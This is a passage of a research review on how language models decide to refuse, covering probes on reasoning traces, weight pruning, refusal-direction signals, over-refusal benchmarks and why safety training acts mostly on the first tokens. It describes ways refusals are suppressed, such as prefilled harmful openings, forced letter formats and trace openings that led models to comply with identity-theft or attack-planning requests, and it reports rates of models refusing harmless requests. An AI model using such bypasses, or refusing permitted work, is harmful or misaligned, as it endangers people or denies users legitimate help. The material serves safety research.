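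Even a model without safety training can complete a refusal if its reply starts with an apology. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that the base version of Olmo-3-7B almost always refused unsafe requests when the researchers started its reply with "I'm sorry". Only seven replies were not refusals, and none of those was harmful. To make such a model refuse, safety training would need to do little more than make the apology likely after unsafe requests.

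The required format of the answer also matters. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) gave two 8-billion-parameter models questions about hazardous topics in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. When the models could answer freely, their hidden states gradually came to favour a refusal across the layers. When they had to choose a lettered option, the letter became the leading prediction in the middle layers instead. The topic made little difference. The opening-words account predicts this effect of format, since a reply that has to begin with a letter can't begin with "I cannot". But format could also have this effect if refusal rests on a forecast of the answer, because a single letter reveals much less than an explanation.

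### Can a model refuse what it can no longer write?

If a model refused by internally drafting the harmful answer, damaging its ability to write such answers should also weaken its refusals. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) report an experiment in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* that is relevant to this prediction, though they did not set out to test it.

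They collected harmful responses from versions of three models that no longer refused, and estimated how much each weight contributed to producing those responses:

I = W × ∂L/∂W

Here L is the loss on the harmful response. A negative I means that setting the weight W to zero should make that response less likely, so the weight supports harmful text. The researchers set the weights with the most negative values to zero, except those also important for ordinary tasks. This removed 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 of the 8 billion in Llama-3.1-8B.

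The models then produced far less harmful text, even when the researchers had disabled refusal by other means, though in that case the replies were often incoherent. The models largely kept their general abilities, and instruction following declined the most. Weights identified from malware alone also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm.

The pruned models could still recognise harmful requests, explain why they were harmful and refuse them. To test recognition and explanation, the researchers had to write the start of each reply, because the models otherwise tended to refuse these harmless tasks too. Pruning the weights responsible for refusal left the ability to write harmful text intact.

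These results count against the idea that a model decides whether to refuse by internally generating the answer with the same weights it would use to write it. Pruning those weights made refusals more common, including on harmless requests for financial advice. However, a model could represent that its answer would contain working malware without being able to write the malware. Such a coarse forecast could have survived the pruning, as the ability to explain harm did. The knowledge behind the harmful answers also survived, since further training on harmful examples largely restored the models' ability to write them.

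### When the wording and the outcome disagree

"How do I kill a Python process?" sounds violent but is about stopping a computer program. *Read the Scene, Not the Script* (Wu, Quan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark built around such mismatches. Each request combines a background sentence that sounds risky or safe with a question whose answer would be harmful or harmless. The benchmark has 150 sets of the four possible combinations, or 600 requests.

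The informative cases are those where the two parts disagree. A model can wrongly answer a question with a harmful result because the background sounds safe, or wrongly refuse a harmless question because the background sounds risky. The table gives both error rates for 12 models, and their sum calculated from the unrounded figures.

| Model | Answered despite a harmful result | Refused despite a harmless result | Sum |
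|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 18% | 65% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22% | 43% | 65% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17% | 49% | 66% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 69% | 18% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 57% | 27% | 84% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 20% | 38% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 84% | 9% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 78% | 5% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 68% | 9% | 77% |
| QwQ-32B | 65% | 9% | 75% |
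| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 18% | 57% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 17% | 46% | 63% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that models rely too heavily on surface wording and neglect consequences. The error rates are high, but the sum of each model's two rates may support a more favourable reading. If only the background mattered, both rates would be 100%, and if only the outcome mattered, both would be zero. A model that refused 40% of requests at random would answer 60% of the harmful questions and refuse 40% of the harmless ones, for a sum of 100%. Every model's sum is below 100%, so when background and outcome conflict, all of them refuse more often because of a harmful outcome than because of a risky background.

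Some of the errors may also be reasonable, because the background sentences convey the user's intentions as well as the tone. A model might decline a harmless question from someone who has just described a plan to hurt people.

The benchmark still can't show that the models forecast their answers, because the question that determines the outcome is part of the request. A classifier that weighted the question more heavily than the background would produce the same pattern.

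Telling models to think about consequences instead of safety helped a little. Qwen2.5-7B answered 50.0% of harmless requests containing sensitive words when its instructions stressed consequences, compared with 45.7% when they stressed safety. With neither instruction, it answered 65.6%, but it also answered far more harmful requests. Even a larger gain would show only that a model can take consequences into account when told to, not that it does so by default.

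*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) comes closer to observing a planned answer. It studied diffusion language models, which begin with blank positions for the whole reply and fill them in over several steps. These models compute hidden states for the reply before they choose any of its words, and a classifier could detect harmful requests from those states. If the classifier had merely detected an upcoming refusal, it should have given high scores to harmless requests that the model refused and low scores to harmful ones that it answered. The results were evidence against that explanation, although a tenth of the refused harmless requests scored above 0.917. But the blank positions can draw on the prompt, so the signal may reflect the request rather than the reply. The paper calls for interventions to establish any causal effect.

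### Do models know when they will refuse?

A model that forecasts its responses might be able to report whether it will refuse. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models to predict whether they would refuse 300 requests and their paraphrases, then gave them the same requests in a fresh conversation. The requests covered ten sensitive topics at five levels of harm, from clearly safe to clearly harmful.

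| Model | Accuracy overall | When it refuses 20–40% of the time | When it refuses 60–80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 77.8% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 66.0% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 55.6% | 66.7% |

Accuracy drops for requests that a model sometimes answers and sometimes refuses. Part of this drop is unavoidable because the outcome varies from one attempt to the next. The results also depend on what counts as a refusal. Gondil included partial refusals, and when he counted only full ones, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 56.8%.

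A simple rule based on how harmful each request was labelled would do about as well overall. The models refused only 0.3% of the requests labelled "borderline" and 57% of those labelled "likely harmful". If they also answered nearly all milder requests and refused nearly all worse ones, a rule that predicts a refusal only for the top two levels would be right about 93% of the time. The labels describe only the requests, so accuracy this high doesn't require a model to represent anything about its future response.

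A better comparison would have a second model make the same predictions, which Gondil didn't do. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes one standard for introspection, under which a model must predict its own behaviour better than an equally informed outsider can. Some fine-tuned models have met this standard, but *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a dispute over the reason. They may have succeeded because models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, and every model is most similar to itself.

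Even if a model could perfectly predict whether it will refuse, that wouldn't show whether it refuses because of the answer it expects to write. Its prediction that it will refuse can't be what causes the refusal. It would have to predict what it would write if it complied, and Gondil's models predicted only whether they would comply.

### The missing experiment

Arditi and colleagues changed a refusal signal, Zhao and colleagues changed how harmful the request appeared, and Orgad and colleagues damaged the model's ability to write the answer. None of these studies changed a model's representation of its planned answer while holding the request fixed, then measured whether the model still refused.

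Li and Harris asked a model for a tutorial that teaches developers to repair security flaws, and replaced the hidden state at the last input token with one from a request to teach attackers to exploit them. The model began by writing that it was "not capable of providing tutorials", then outlined how developers could repair the flaws anyway. A random vector of the same size didn't have this effect. The opening moved towards refusal but the content that followed was still harmless, which is hard to explain if the refusal came from a prediction of that content. But this is a single example, and the transplanted state carried information about the harmful request as well as any plan for answering it.

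The filing cabinet request could be used for a cleaner test. A model that complies might recommend a locksmith or explain how to bypass the lock. Researchers could add an instruction to the prompt asking for one or the other and calculate the average difference in hidden states between the two versions. They could then use that difference to steer the model on the original request. To rule out an effect of the opening words, they would start every reply with the same neutral phrase, such as "Most office cabinets", then sample many continuations and count the refusals.

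The steering would have to pass three checks. When the model answers, the content should change from one kind of advice to the other; otherwise the steering hasn't changed its plan. A probe for the harmfulness of the request should give the same reading as before, because a different reading may mean that the steering made the request itself look more dangerous to the model. Steering of the same strength that changes only the layout of the answer, such as a list instead of a paragraph, should not change whether the model refuses.

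If refusals then became more common as the planned answer changed from calling a locksmith to opening the lock, they would depend on a forecast of the answer. If the refusal rate stayed the same despite that change, it would be evidence against the forecast account, at least for that model. Changing the plan may be the hardest part, since Hanna and Ameisen mostly failed when they tried to change which animal would appear in a story.

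## When does a reasoning model decide to refuse?

A chat model that answers immediately can forecast its answer only in its hidden states, while a reasoning model could also write the forecast in its reasoning trace. For example, if a user asks how to open a locked filing cabinet without the key, the model could outline the method in the trace, notice that a thief could use it, and then refuse. The tested models seldom seem to do this. Before the trace begins, probes can usually predict whether the model will refuse. For some borderline requests, the outcome is still undetermined at that point, but the first sentence of the trace may determine it.

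### Predicting refusals from the first token

Esakkiraja and colleagues could read a model's choice to use a tool before the model started reasoning, and Ri and colleagues asked whether the same holds for refusals. They tested Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B on 2,500 harmful requests, most of them disguised to get past safety training, and 6,750 harmless ones, many of which look dangerous. They counted a final response as a refusal if at least three of four classifiers labelled it as one.

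A linear probe on the hidden state of the trace's first token predicted whether the model would refuse with an AUROC of 0.84–0.95 (chance is 0.5). Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on refused and answered requests, was 76–88%. These scores are for harmful and harmless requests taken separately, so they can't be explained by the probe just telling the two apart. On the combined set, the AUROC reached 0.97.

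Classifiers that saw only the text of the first token had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.60, close to chance, so the probe wasn't simply reading that word. But this control doesn't rule out that the probe used information about the request, which is where most of the useful information would be. For example, the harmless requests came from several datasets, and GPT-OSS-20B refused 58% of the requests in one and 3% in another. A probe that identified the dataset would beat chance without detecting any decision. A classifier trained on the text of the request would be a better baseline.

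Ri and colleagues also trained probes at 20 positions along the prompt. The probes were weak until near the end, where their accuracy rose sharply. Some of this delay is unavoidable, because at earlier positions the model has processed only part of the request.

Once the trace is under way, the two outcomes become harder to tell apart. To measure this, the researchers compared traces that ended in refusal with traces that ended in compliance:

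J = ‖μ_R − μ_C‖² / V

Here μ_R and μ_C are the average hidden states of the two groups at a given point in the trace, and V is the variance within the groups. J was high at the first token, fell in the middle of the trace and rose again at the end. Ri and colleagues call this the "refusal valley" and found it in all nine models they checked, the largest with 32 billion parameters. Hidden states in the middle of a trace mostly reflect whatever the model is writing about. This increases V and would lower J even if the model's leaning stayed the same, so the valley doesn't mean that the models reconsider whether to refuse halfway through.

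### What the first fifth of the trace settles

To find out whether the trace could still change the outcome, Ri and colleagues sampled eight traces per request and cut each one off after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. They then sampled eight final responses from each prefix and calculated the continuation variance:

Continuation variance = average of 4q(1 − q) over the prefixes

Here q is the share of the eight responses that are refusals. A prefix contributes 0 if all eight responses agree and 1 if they split evenly. With one refusal in eight, it contributes 4 × 0.125 × 0.875 ≈ 0.44. If every response were a coin flip, the average would be 0.875 rather than 1, because eight flips often split unevenly.

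After 20% of the trace, the continuation variance was below 0.2 in all four models, and it fell further as the prefixes grew. The variance would be 0.2 if one prefix in five led to an even split and the rest to unanimous responses. Ri and colleagues conclude that the beginning of the trace sets a direction and the rest mostly follows it.

This doesn't show that the request had determined the outcome. If four of the eight traces about the filing cabinet always led to a refusal and the other four always led to help, the continuation variance would be zero, even though the request alone made refusal and help equally likely.

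It is also unclear how much the later reasoning could have changed the answer. If Ri and colleagues made the models answer as soon as the trace was cut off, as they did in a related experiment, further reasoning might still have led to a different answer.

For a more direct comparison, the researchers switched the reasoning off altogether, sampling 32 responses to each request with reasoning and 32 without. The majority outcome stayed the same for 70–97% of requests, depending on the model and on whether the requests were harmful. With reasoning, Qwen3, Olmo-3 and Phi-4 tended to comply more often with both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both, so the changes were not clear improvements. Forcing the models to reason past their usual stopping point made little further difference.

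### Sentences that look like deliberation

In some traces, the model does seem to weigh the request. It might write that the user is probably locked out of their own cabinet, then that it has no way to check. Ri and colleagues had three other language models label every sentence in 2,000 traces as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of the traces, depending on the model, changed direction at least once.

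For each change, the researchers sampled 100 final responses from the text just before it and 100 from the text just after. They called the change meaningful if the refusal rate shifted by a statistically significant amount, and performative if it didn't. The last column below is calculated from their averages.

| Model | Changes of direction per trace | Meaningful changes per trace | Share that were meaningful |
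|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.20 | 0.10 | 8% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1.43 | 0.19 | 13% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.66 | 0.14 | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.32 | 0.09 | 28% |

About three quarters of the changes came when at least 95 of the 100 responses already agreed. The test probably missed some real effects among the rest, because a shift from 50 refusals to 60 would usually not be statistically significant. Of the meaningful changes, 87–98% moved the outcome in the direction the text suggested. So the models' written doubts sometimes affect the outcome, but a reader can't tell which ones do from the trace alone.

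Ri and colleagues then tried nine existing safety methods, and none made any of the four models both refuse more harmful requests and answer more harmless ones. One method starts the trace with "Let's think about safety first." In Olmo-3, this reduced compliance with harmful requests from 71% to 31%, but it raised refusals of harmless ones from 21% to 49%. Meaningful changes of direction also fell from 0.19 to 0.03 per trace. Fine-tuning models on their own safety reasoning had a similar effect. Fine-tuning on traces from other sources largely preserved the number of meaningful changes and made refusals harder to predict at the first token, lowering the AUROC by 0.11.

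### When the trace decides the outcome

Yamaguchi and colleagues gave four reasoning models 2,446 requests and sampled five traces for each request and five responses from each completed trace. A language model scored every response from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. The researchers then compared the variation in scores across all 25 responses to a request with the variation among responses that shared a trace, a comparison that continuation variance leaves out.

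| Model | Standard deviation, same request | Standard deviation, same request and trace |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that models do not make every refusal decision before the trace begins. The averages for the first three models are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Suppose a model produces five responses from each of five traces, and refuses in 24 of the 25. The standard deviation of all 25 scores is 0.20. Within traces, the standard deviation is 0 for four traces and 0.40 for the fifth, which averages 0.08. The average within traces is therefore less than half the overall standard deviation, even if the trace had no effect on the one response that complied. The drop for GPT-OSS-20B, about 93%, is too large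 to explain this way.

The results for individual requests are more convincing. For some requests, the model consistently refused after certain traces and consistently complied after others, which would almost never happen by chance. The standard deviation for these requests was at least 0.43 overall but at most 0.03 within a trace.

These requests are compatible with the high probe scores. A model might always refuse 30 of 100 requests, always answer 30, and be equally likely to do either with the other 40. A probe that detected only these tendencies would have an AUROC of 0.92, even though the outcome of 40 requests was still open. AUROC measures how well a probe ranks different requests, so repeated sampling is needed to show whether the outcome of a single request is settled.

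To see where in the trace the outcome was settled, Yamaguchi and colleagues took 32 of these borderline requests for each of two models. They cut each trace off after every sentence and had the model write the rest of the trace and the response ten times from each cutoff. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the outcome was usually settled within the first few sentences, and often after just one. In GPT-OSS-20B, it settled gradually over the trace.

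One possible reason is that the Llama model learned by imitating traces from DeepSeek-R1, and may have learned to write what looks like deliberation without using it to decide whether to refuse. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B to reason about written safety policies and rewarded it for the results. But the two models also differ in size and design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

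The researchers also started the Llama model's trace with various opening sentences and sampled 15 continuations from each. The model tended to comply when the opening presented the task as the model's own ("I'm trying to figure out how…") and to refuse when it presented the task as someone else's request ("someone is asking me…"). Most of the differences in outcome fit this pattern. The table groups the openings for four requests by this framing and gives the average compliance scores.

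| Request | Openings that present it as the model's own task | Openings that present it as someone's request |
|---|---|---|
| Commit identity theft | 0.18–0.98 | 0.00–0.07 |
| Steal personal information | 0.32–0.98 | 0.00 |
| Create a hoax website | 0.60–0.77 | 0.00 |
| Plan an eco-terrorism attack | 0.90–0.93 | 0.00 |

The same sentences had broadly similar effects on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, another model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The request and the harm a full answer could do are the same within each row, so the opening words mattered most, at least for these requests.

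*SafeKey* (2025) describes a similar pattern in 30 responses from each of two models. Traces typically began by restating the request, and the next sentence usually indicated how the model would proceed. In some cases, though, a model considered safety at the start and still answered the harmful request.

### Refusal signals that collapse

In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with chat models from the same families that answer without reasoning. They derived refusal directions from the chat models and measured how strongly each model's hidden states pointed along them. On harmful requests, this refusal signal was partly similar in the two kinds of model while they processed the prompt. At the first generated token, it stayed strong in the chat models but dropped in the reasoning models. Relative to the average strength of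 the signal, the gap between the two kinds of model widened by 189% in the 8B pair, 100% in the 14B pair and only 20% in the 7B pair.

The drop may not mean that the model has decided to comply. Chat models tend to begin refusals with "I'm sorry", but the distilled models begin almost every trace with "Okay" or "Alright", even those that end in a refusal. A direction derived from chat models may mainly track whether an apology is about to start. In the 8B model, the signal also dropped on harmless requests.

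This also explains how the signal can drop at the token where Ri and colleagues' probe works well. Even if the signal falls for every request, it can still be higher for requests the model will refuse than for those it will answer.

But the first token affects the outcome. When Yang and colleagues forced the trace to begin with the word "Safety", harmful responses on one benchmark fell from 49% to 20% in the 7B model and from 37% to 4% in the 8B model. Longer phrases such as "Let's think about safety first." did not generally work better.

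They then trained an artificial token for this position, changing nothing else in the model. It reduced harmful responses to 5% and 2%, but errors on a test of unnecessary refusals rose from 13% to 37% in the 7B model and from 5% to 12% in the 8B model. The same kind of token at the start of the prompt didn't reduce harmful responses.

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a probe to distinguish refusals of harmful requests from ordinary chat responses, then applied it to every token of a reasoning trace. In models that often comply with harmful requests, the probe's refusal score rose, levelled off, and then fell sharply at the last few tokens, which mark the end of the reasoning. In better-aligned models, such as Phi-4-Reasoning, the score fell little or not at all at those tokens.

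The high score in the middle may reflect the harmful subject rather than an intention to refuse, because the probe's training examples of refusals all involved harmful requests. That would fit the refusal valley, which Ri and colleagues also found in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, one of the models with a cliff. If every trace about a harmful request scores high in the middle, the score there can't distinguish traces that end in refusal from those that end in compliance.

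Interventions gave stronger evidence that something near the end of the trace suppresses refusals. Yin and colleagues identified the attention heads that lowered the refusal score most at the cliff. Switching off 3% of the heads brought harmful responses below 10%. Cutting the reasoning short and making the model answer also reduced the cliff and led to more refusals. In these models, the reasoning contributes to compliance, and a refusal signal that is readable for most of the trace can still be suppressed at the end.

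The researchers also used the cliff to choose training data. From about 40,000 safety examples, they selected the 700 for which the refusal score fell furthest between the plateau and the end of the trace. Training two distilled models on these examples reduced harmful responses on two benchmarks from 19–38% to 3–6%. Training on the full dataset reduced them further, to 1–2.5%, but did slightly more damage to general knowledge.

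It is unclear how much the selection contributed, because the comparison methods all used thousands of examples. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoned Safety Alignment* that 500 randomly chosen examples of another kind of safety data worked nearly as well as 80,000.

An early signal of whether a model will refuse can be followed by a late change of outcome if the written trace can strengthen or weaken that signal. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond a Single Direction* that refusal in one distilled model depends on both its hidden states and the text of its trace.

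### Drafting an answer and judging it

None of these experiments shows a model refusing because it drafted an answer and judged it harmful. A trace can discuss safety at length without containing a draft. In one example from Yamaguchi and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B identifies the request as a type its policy disallows and concludes it must refuse, without outlining an answer.

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, looked for harmful drafts more systematically. They gave four open reasoning models 1,000 harmful requests and had a classifier score the harmfulness of each trace and answer. Most traces contained little harmful content, and when a trace was harmful, the answer tended to be harmful too. This suggests that the models did not often draft a dangerous answer and then reject it. The test wouldn't detect whether a model forecast the answer in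 its hidden states without writing it down.

Kim and Kumar then trained a model to do what the others rarely did. On harmful requests, they gave it the reward

r = harmfulness of the trace + safety of the answer

with a cap on the first term, so that the model had no reason to make its trace ever more harmful. The resulting model, SEAR, works through a harmful request in its trace before declining it. But the reward doesn't require the refusal to depend on what the trace contains. A model could also earn it by recognising a harmful request, writing something harmful and refusing out of habit.

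The method closest to judging a draft comes from Cao and colleagues, who trained models to follow a fixed format. The model summarises the answer it would give, checks the summary against safety policies, and then answers or refuses. They reason that a disguised request can hide its purpose, but the answer reveals it. On one benchmark, which included both plain and disguised requests, the training raised Llama-3.1-8B's share of safe responses from 50% to 90%. The model also answered slightly more harmless requests.

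The format allows the model to base a refusal on the draft, but the results don't show that it does. In the training data, harmful requests always came with unsafe summaries and harmless requests with safe ones, so the model could have learned to decide from the request. Researchers could test this by keeping the request about the filing cabinet and replacing a summary that explains how to bypass the lock with one that recommends a locksmith. If the model then answered instead of refusing, its decision would depend on the draft.

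Two of Cao and colleagues' other results suggest that the draft may not be essential. They built their own version of a method that has the model reason about safety policies without drafting an answer first. Against two kinds of attack, it gave safe responses 90% of the time, compared with 93% for the drafting method, and the two answered almost the same share of harmless requests. The safest model, at 99% on the first benchmark, was trained further with rewards for safe summaries as well as safe answers. Its summaries were mostly harmless even under attack, so the check had few harmful ones to catch.

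## Why does safety training act mostly on the first tokens?

Safety training changes the first few tokens of a reply much more than the rest. One likely reason is that those tokens usually determine whether the reply will be harmful. Another is that a model needs little training to continue a refusal it has already begun. Both could hold even if the model looks ahead. Reinforcement learning adjusts the first token according to how harmful the finished reply is likely to be, so a model could forecast its answers and still be shallowly aligned.

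### The original measurement

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base models. They generated answers to 330 harmful instructions using a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused them. At every position in these answers, they gave each chat model and its base model the text so far and measured how much their next-token probabilities differed.

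Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = Σ p(v) × log [ p(v) / q(v) ]

Here p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the chat model and the base model give to token v, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Suppose a reply can open only with "I" or "Sure". If the chat model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the base model gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is 0.9 × log 9 + 0.1 × log (1/9), or about 1.76 with natural logarithms. The divergence is zero if both models give each token the same probability.

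For both pairs of models, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. The text was a harmful answer, so a low divergence at token 20 means the chat model, given the first 19 tokens of that answer, would continue it much as the base model would. A shallowly aligned model therefore tends to complete a harmful answer once the first few tokens are in place.

Qi and colleagues also started the base models' replies with a refusal phrase and let the models continue. The table shows how often the resulting replies were harmful.

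| Opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The chat version of Llama opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the instructions. As with Olmo-3-7B, safety training could achieve most of its effect by making a few such phrases likely. Even so, about one in seven replies that began with "I apologize" was harmful.

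### How far later models repeat it

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) measured refusals rather than divergence in newer models, including Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, GPT-OSS and Claude Sonnet 4. Once a harmful answer was under way, refusal rates fell from nearly 100% to below 10% in models including GPT-OSS. Claude Sonnet 4 was more robust, but its rate still fell below 25% when the harmful text was longer.

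The divergence doesn't always fall to zero. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues found that it dropped from about 1.8 to about 0.5 over the first 20 tokens in Llama-3.1-8B. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, still made the tokens of unsafe answers less likely well past the opening. The paper's measure of this suppression, on which zero means no change, averaged 3.3 at positions 20–100.

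Safety training doesn't always act mostly on the first tokens. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains reasoning models to consider safety in their traces, and reports a divergence that stays high throughout the trace and the answer on safety prompts but is very low on general prompts. The high divergence could partly reflect a new style of reasoning, so it doesn't show by itself that the later changes prevent harm.

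### Expected harm, one token at a time

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, offers a mathematical explanation. It starts from a judge that gives every finished reply a harm score between 0 and 1. Training tries to lower the average score while keeping the model close to the base model:

minimize λ × E[Harm(y)] + D(model ‖ base)

Here y is the complete reply, E is the average over replies the model would write, and λ sets how much harm counts relative to divergence from the base model. Young then defines three quantities for each position t:

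Expected harm: hₜ = E[ Harm(y) | y₁, …, yₜ ]

Change in expected harm: Δₜ = hₜ − hₜ₋₁

Harm information: Iₜ = E[ Δₜ² ]

Expected harm is the average harm score of the replies the model might still write, given the text so far. Harm information measures how much the token at position t typically changes that average. The harm information of all the tokens adds up to the variance of the harm score.

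A reply in which only two tokens matter shows how this works. The model's first token refuses or complies, each with probability 0.5. A refusal is always harmless. If the model complies, its second token averts harm 10% of the time, for instance by turning to a harmless alternative. Otherwise, the reply gets a harm score of 1. Before the model writes anything, expected harm is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

| What the model writes | Probability | Expected harm before | Expected harm after | Change |
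|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token refuses | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0 | −0.45 |
| First token complies | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.9 | +0.45 |
| Second token averts harm | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Second token continues | 0.45 | 0.9 | 1 | +0.1 |

Squaring the changes and weighting them by their probabilities gives the harm information:

I₁ = 0.5 × 0.45² + 0.5 × 0.45² = 0.2025

I₂ = 0.05 × 0.9² + 0.45 × 0.1² = 0.045

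These add up to 0.2475, the variance (0.45 × 0.55) of a score that is 1 with probability 0.45 and 0 otherwise. The first token accounts for 82% of this variance.

### Where the training signal goes

Young's main result is a formula for the gradient of expected harm, which shows how each token contributes to the change that training makes to the weights:

∇E[Harm(y)] = Σₜ E[ Cov( hₜ , ∇ log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ) ]

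The second term in the covariance, called the score, is the change in the weights that would make token yₜ more likely. The covariance is large when making some tokens more likely would substantially change the expected harm.

The derivation starts from a standard identity: the gradient is the average of the harm score times the sum of all the tokens' scores, where a token's score is the gradient of its log-probability. Young rewrites the harm score as the initial expected harm plus the change Δ in expected harm at each token. For the token at position t, only the change at t remains. Changes at earlier tokens drop out because the preceding text has already fixed them and the score at t averages to zero, and changes at later tokens drop out because they average to zero whichever token the model picks at t.

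In the example, suppose training can adjust the log-odds of complying at the first token and the log-odds of averting harm at the second. The gradient's magnitude is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.225 for the first token, five times the 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.045 for the second.

If the reply continues for another 200 tokens and none of them affects its harm score, expected harm stays constant over those tokens. The covariance of a constant with anything is zero, so they contribute nothing to the gradient. Young calls the position of the last token that affects harm the harm horizon, which is 2 in the example. For tokens that affect harm only slightly, Young shows that the squared size of the gradient is at most proportional to their harm information.

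On this account, shallow alignment is the best solution to the standard objective when the opening of a reply determines how harmful it is. More data or better optimization wouldn't change that, so Young proposes adding a penalty for failing to return to a refusal.

If harm information matters, postponing the decision should also move the effect of training later. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment before a token that records its decision. The divergence between the aligned and unaligned versions was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision token and then faded. Young's account predicts this pattern, but training that targets a decision token directly would probably have its largest effect there anyway.

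### What shallow training implies about forecasts

The gradient at the first token depends on h₁, which is an average over complete replies. Suppose the model receives two similar requests about a locked filing cabinet and complies with each half the time. For the first request, 90% of the compliant replies explain how to bypass the lock, which the judge scores as harmful. For the second, nearly all recommend a locksmith and only 5% are harmful. The pressure to refuse with the first token is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.225 for the first request and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.0125 for the second, even if the compliant replies to both would open with "Sure".

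Training can therefore depend on the content of the expected answer even when it changes only the opening. A model that forecasts its answer could learn from this signal to refuse the first request and answer the second. Its refusals would still be shallow in the sense that Qi and colleagues measured, so shallow behaviour is not evidence that the model lacks a forecast.

Training scores complete replies, so the model could learn which types of request tend to lead to low rewards without forecasting its reply. The concentration of safety training on the first tokens is therefore not evidence of a forecast.

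A model can also encode information about harm that its replies don't reflect. Zhang and colleagues interrupted responses at various depths by inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. Linear probes on the hidden states at this marker distinguished harmful from benign responses with over 99.5% accuracy, including in models that would have continued the harmful answer. Probes on the last token of the response did worse. This shows that the models encode whether the text they have already read is harmful, which is different from forecasting whether later text will be.

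### Does the opening really settle the harm?

The zero-gradient result is exact only if later tokens can never change the judge's verdict. Language models give every token a nonzero probability, so a reply that opens with "Sure" can still turn into a refusal, which a judge that reads the whole reply would score as harmless. Later tokens in real replies therefore usually have a small but nonzero amount of harm information, and Young's bound for small values is more relevant than the exact theorem.

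Harm can also arise late. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) assumes that a response stays harmful once it has become harmful, whatever follows. This still allows a long answer to remain harmless until it gives a dangerous detail at token 150. Much of the harm information would then be at that point, and by Young's formula training would concentrate there. If Young is right, OpenAI's safe-completion training, which scores the whole answer, should therefore act deeper in the reply than training that only distinguishes refusing from complying, but the theory can't predict how much deeper without measurements of harm information in real replies.

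### Shared weights

Young's main analysis treats each position as having its own adjustable parameters. Real models use the same weights at every position, so changing them to affect the first token also changes later ones. In an appendix, Young shows that the divergence beyond the harm horizon can therefore be above zero, but these late changes are unrelated to expected harm. The model might write differently at token 100 without becoming any more likely to return to a refusal.

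The residual divergence that Bach and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B fits this prediction. The DPO result is harder to dismiss as a side effect because it is specific to the tokens of unsafe answers. Young's argument also doesn't rule out useful side effects. The harm score is constant beyond the horizon, so no change there could be related to it, but a general tendency to refuse that the model learned at the first token could still help if someone else supplies the start of a harmful answer. Young suggests measuring both the late divergence and the probability of returning to a refusal, which would show whether it does.

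### Weak and strong penalties

Young predicts that the trained model's divergence at each position is at most proportional to λ² × Iₜ. This holds only when λ is small, so that training barely changes the model. Safety training changes the model more than that, since it reduced Llama-2-7B's rate of harmful replies from 68.6% to zero.

The objective also has an exact solution for any λ. The ideal model multiplies the base model's probability for each complete reply by exp(−λ × Harm(y)) and rescales the results to add up to 1. For the two-token example, this gives:

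| λ | First token refuses | Second token averts harm, after complying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 50% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 11% |
| 1 | 70% | 23% |
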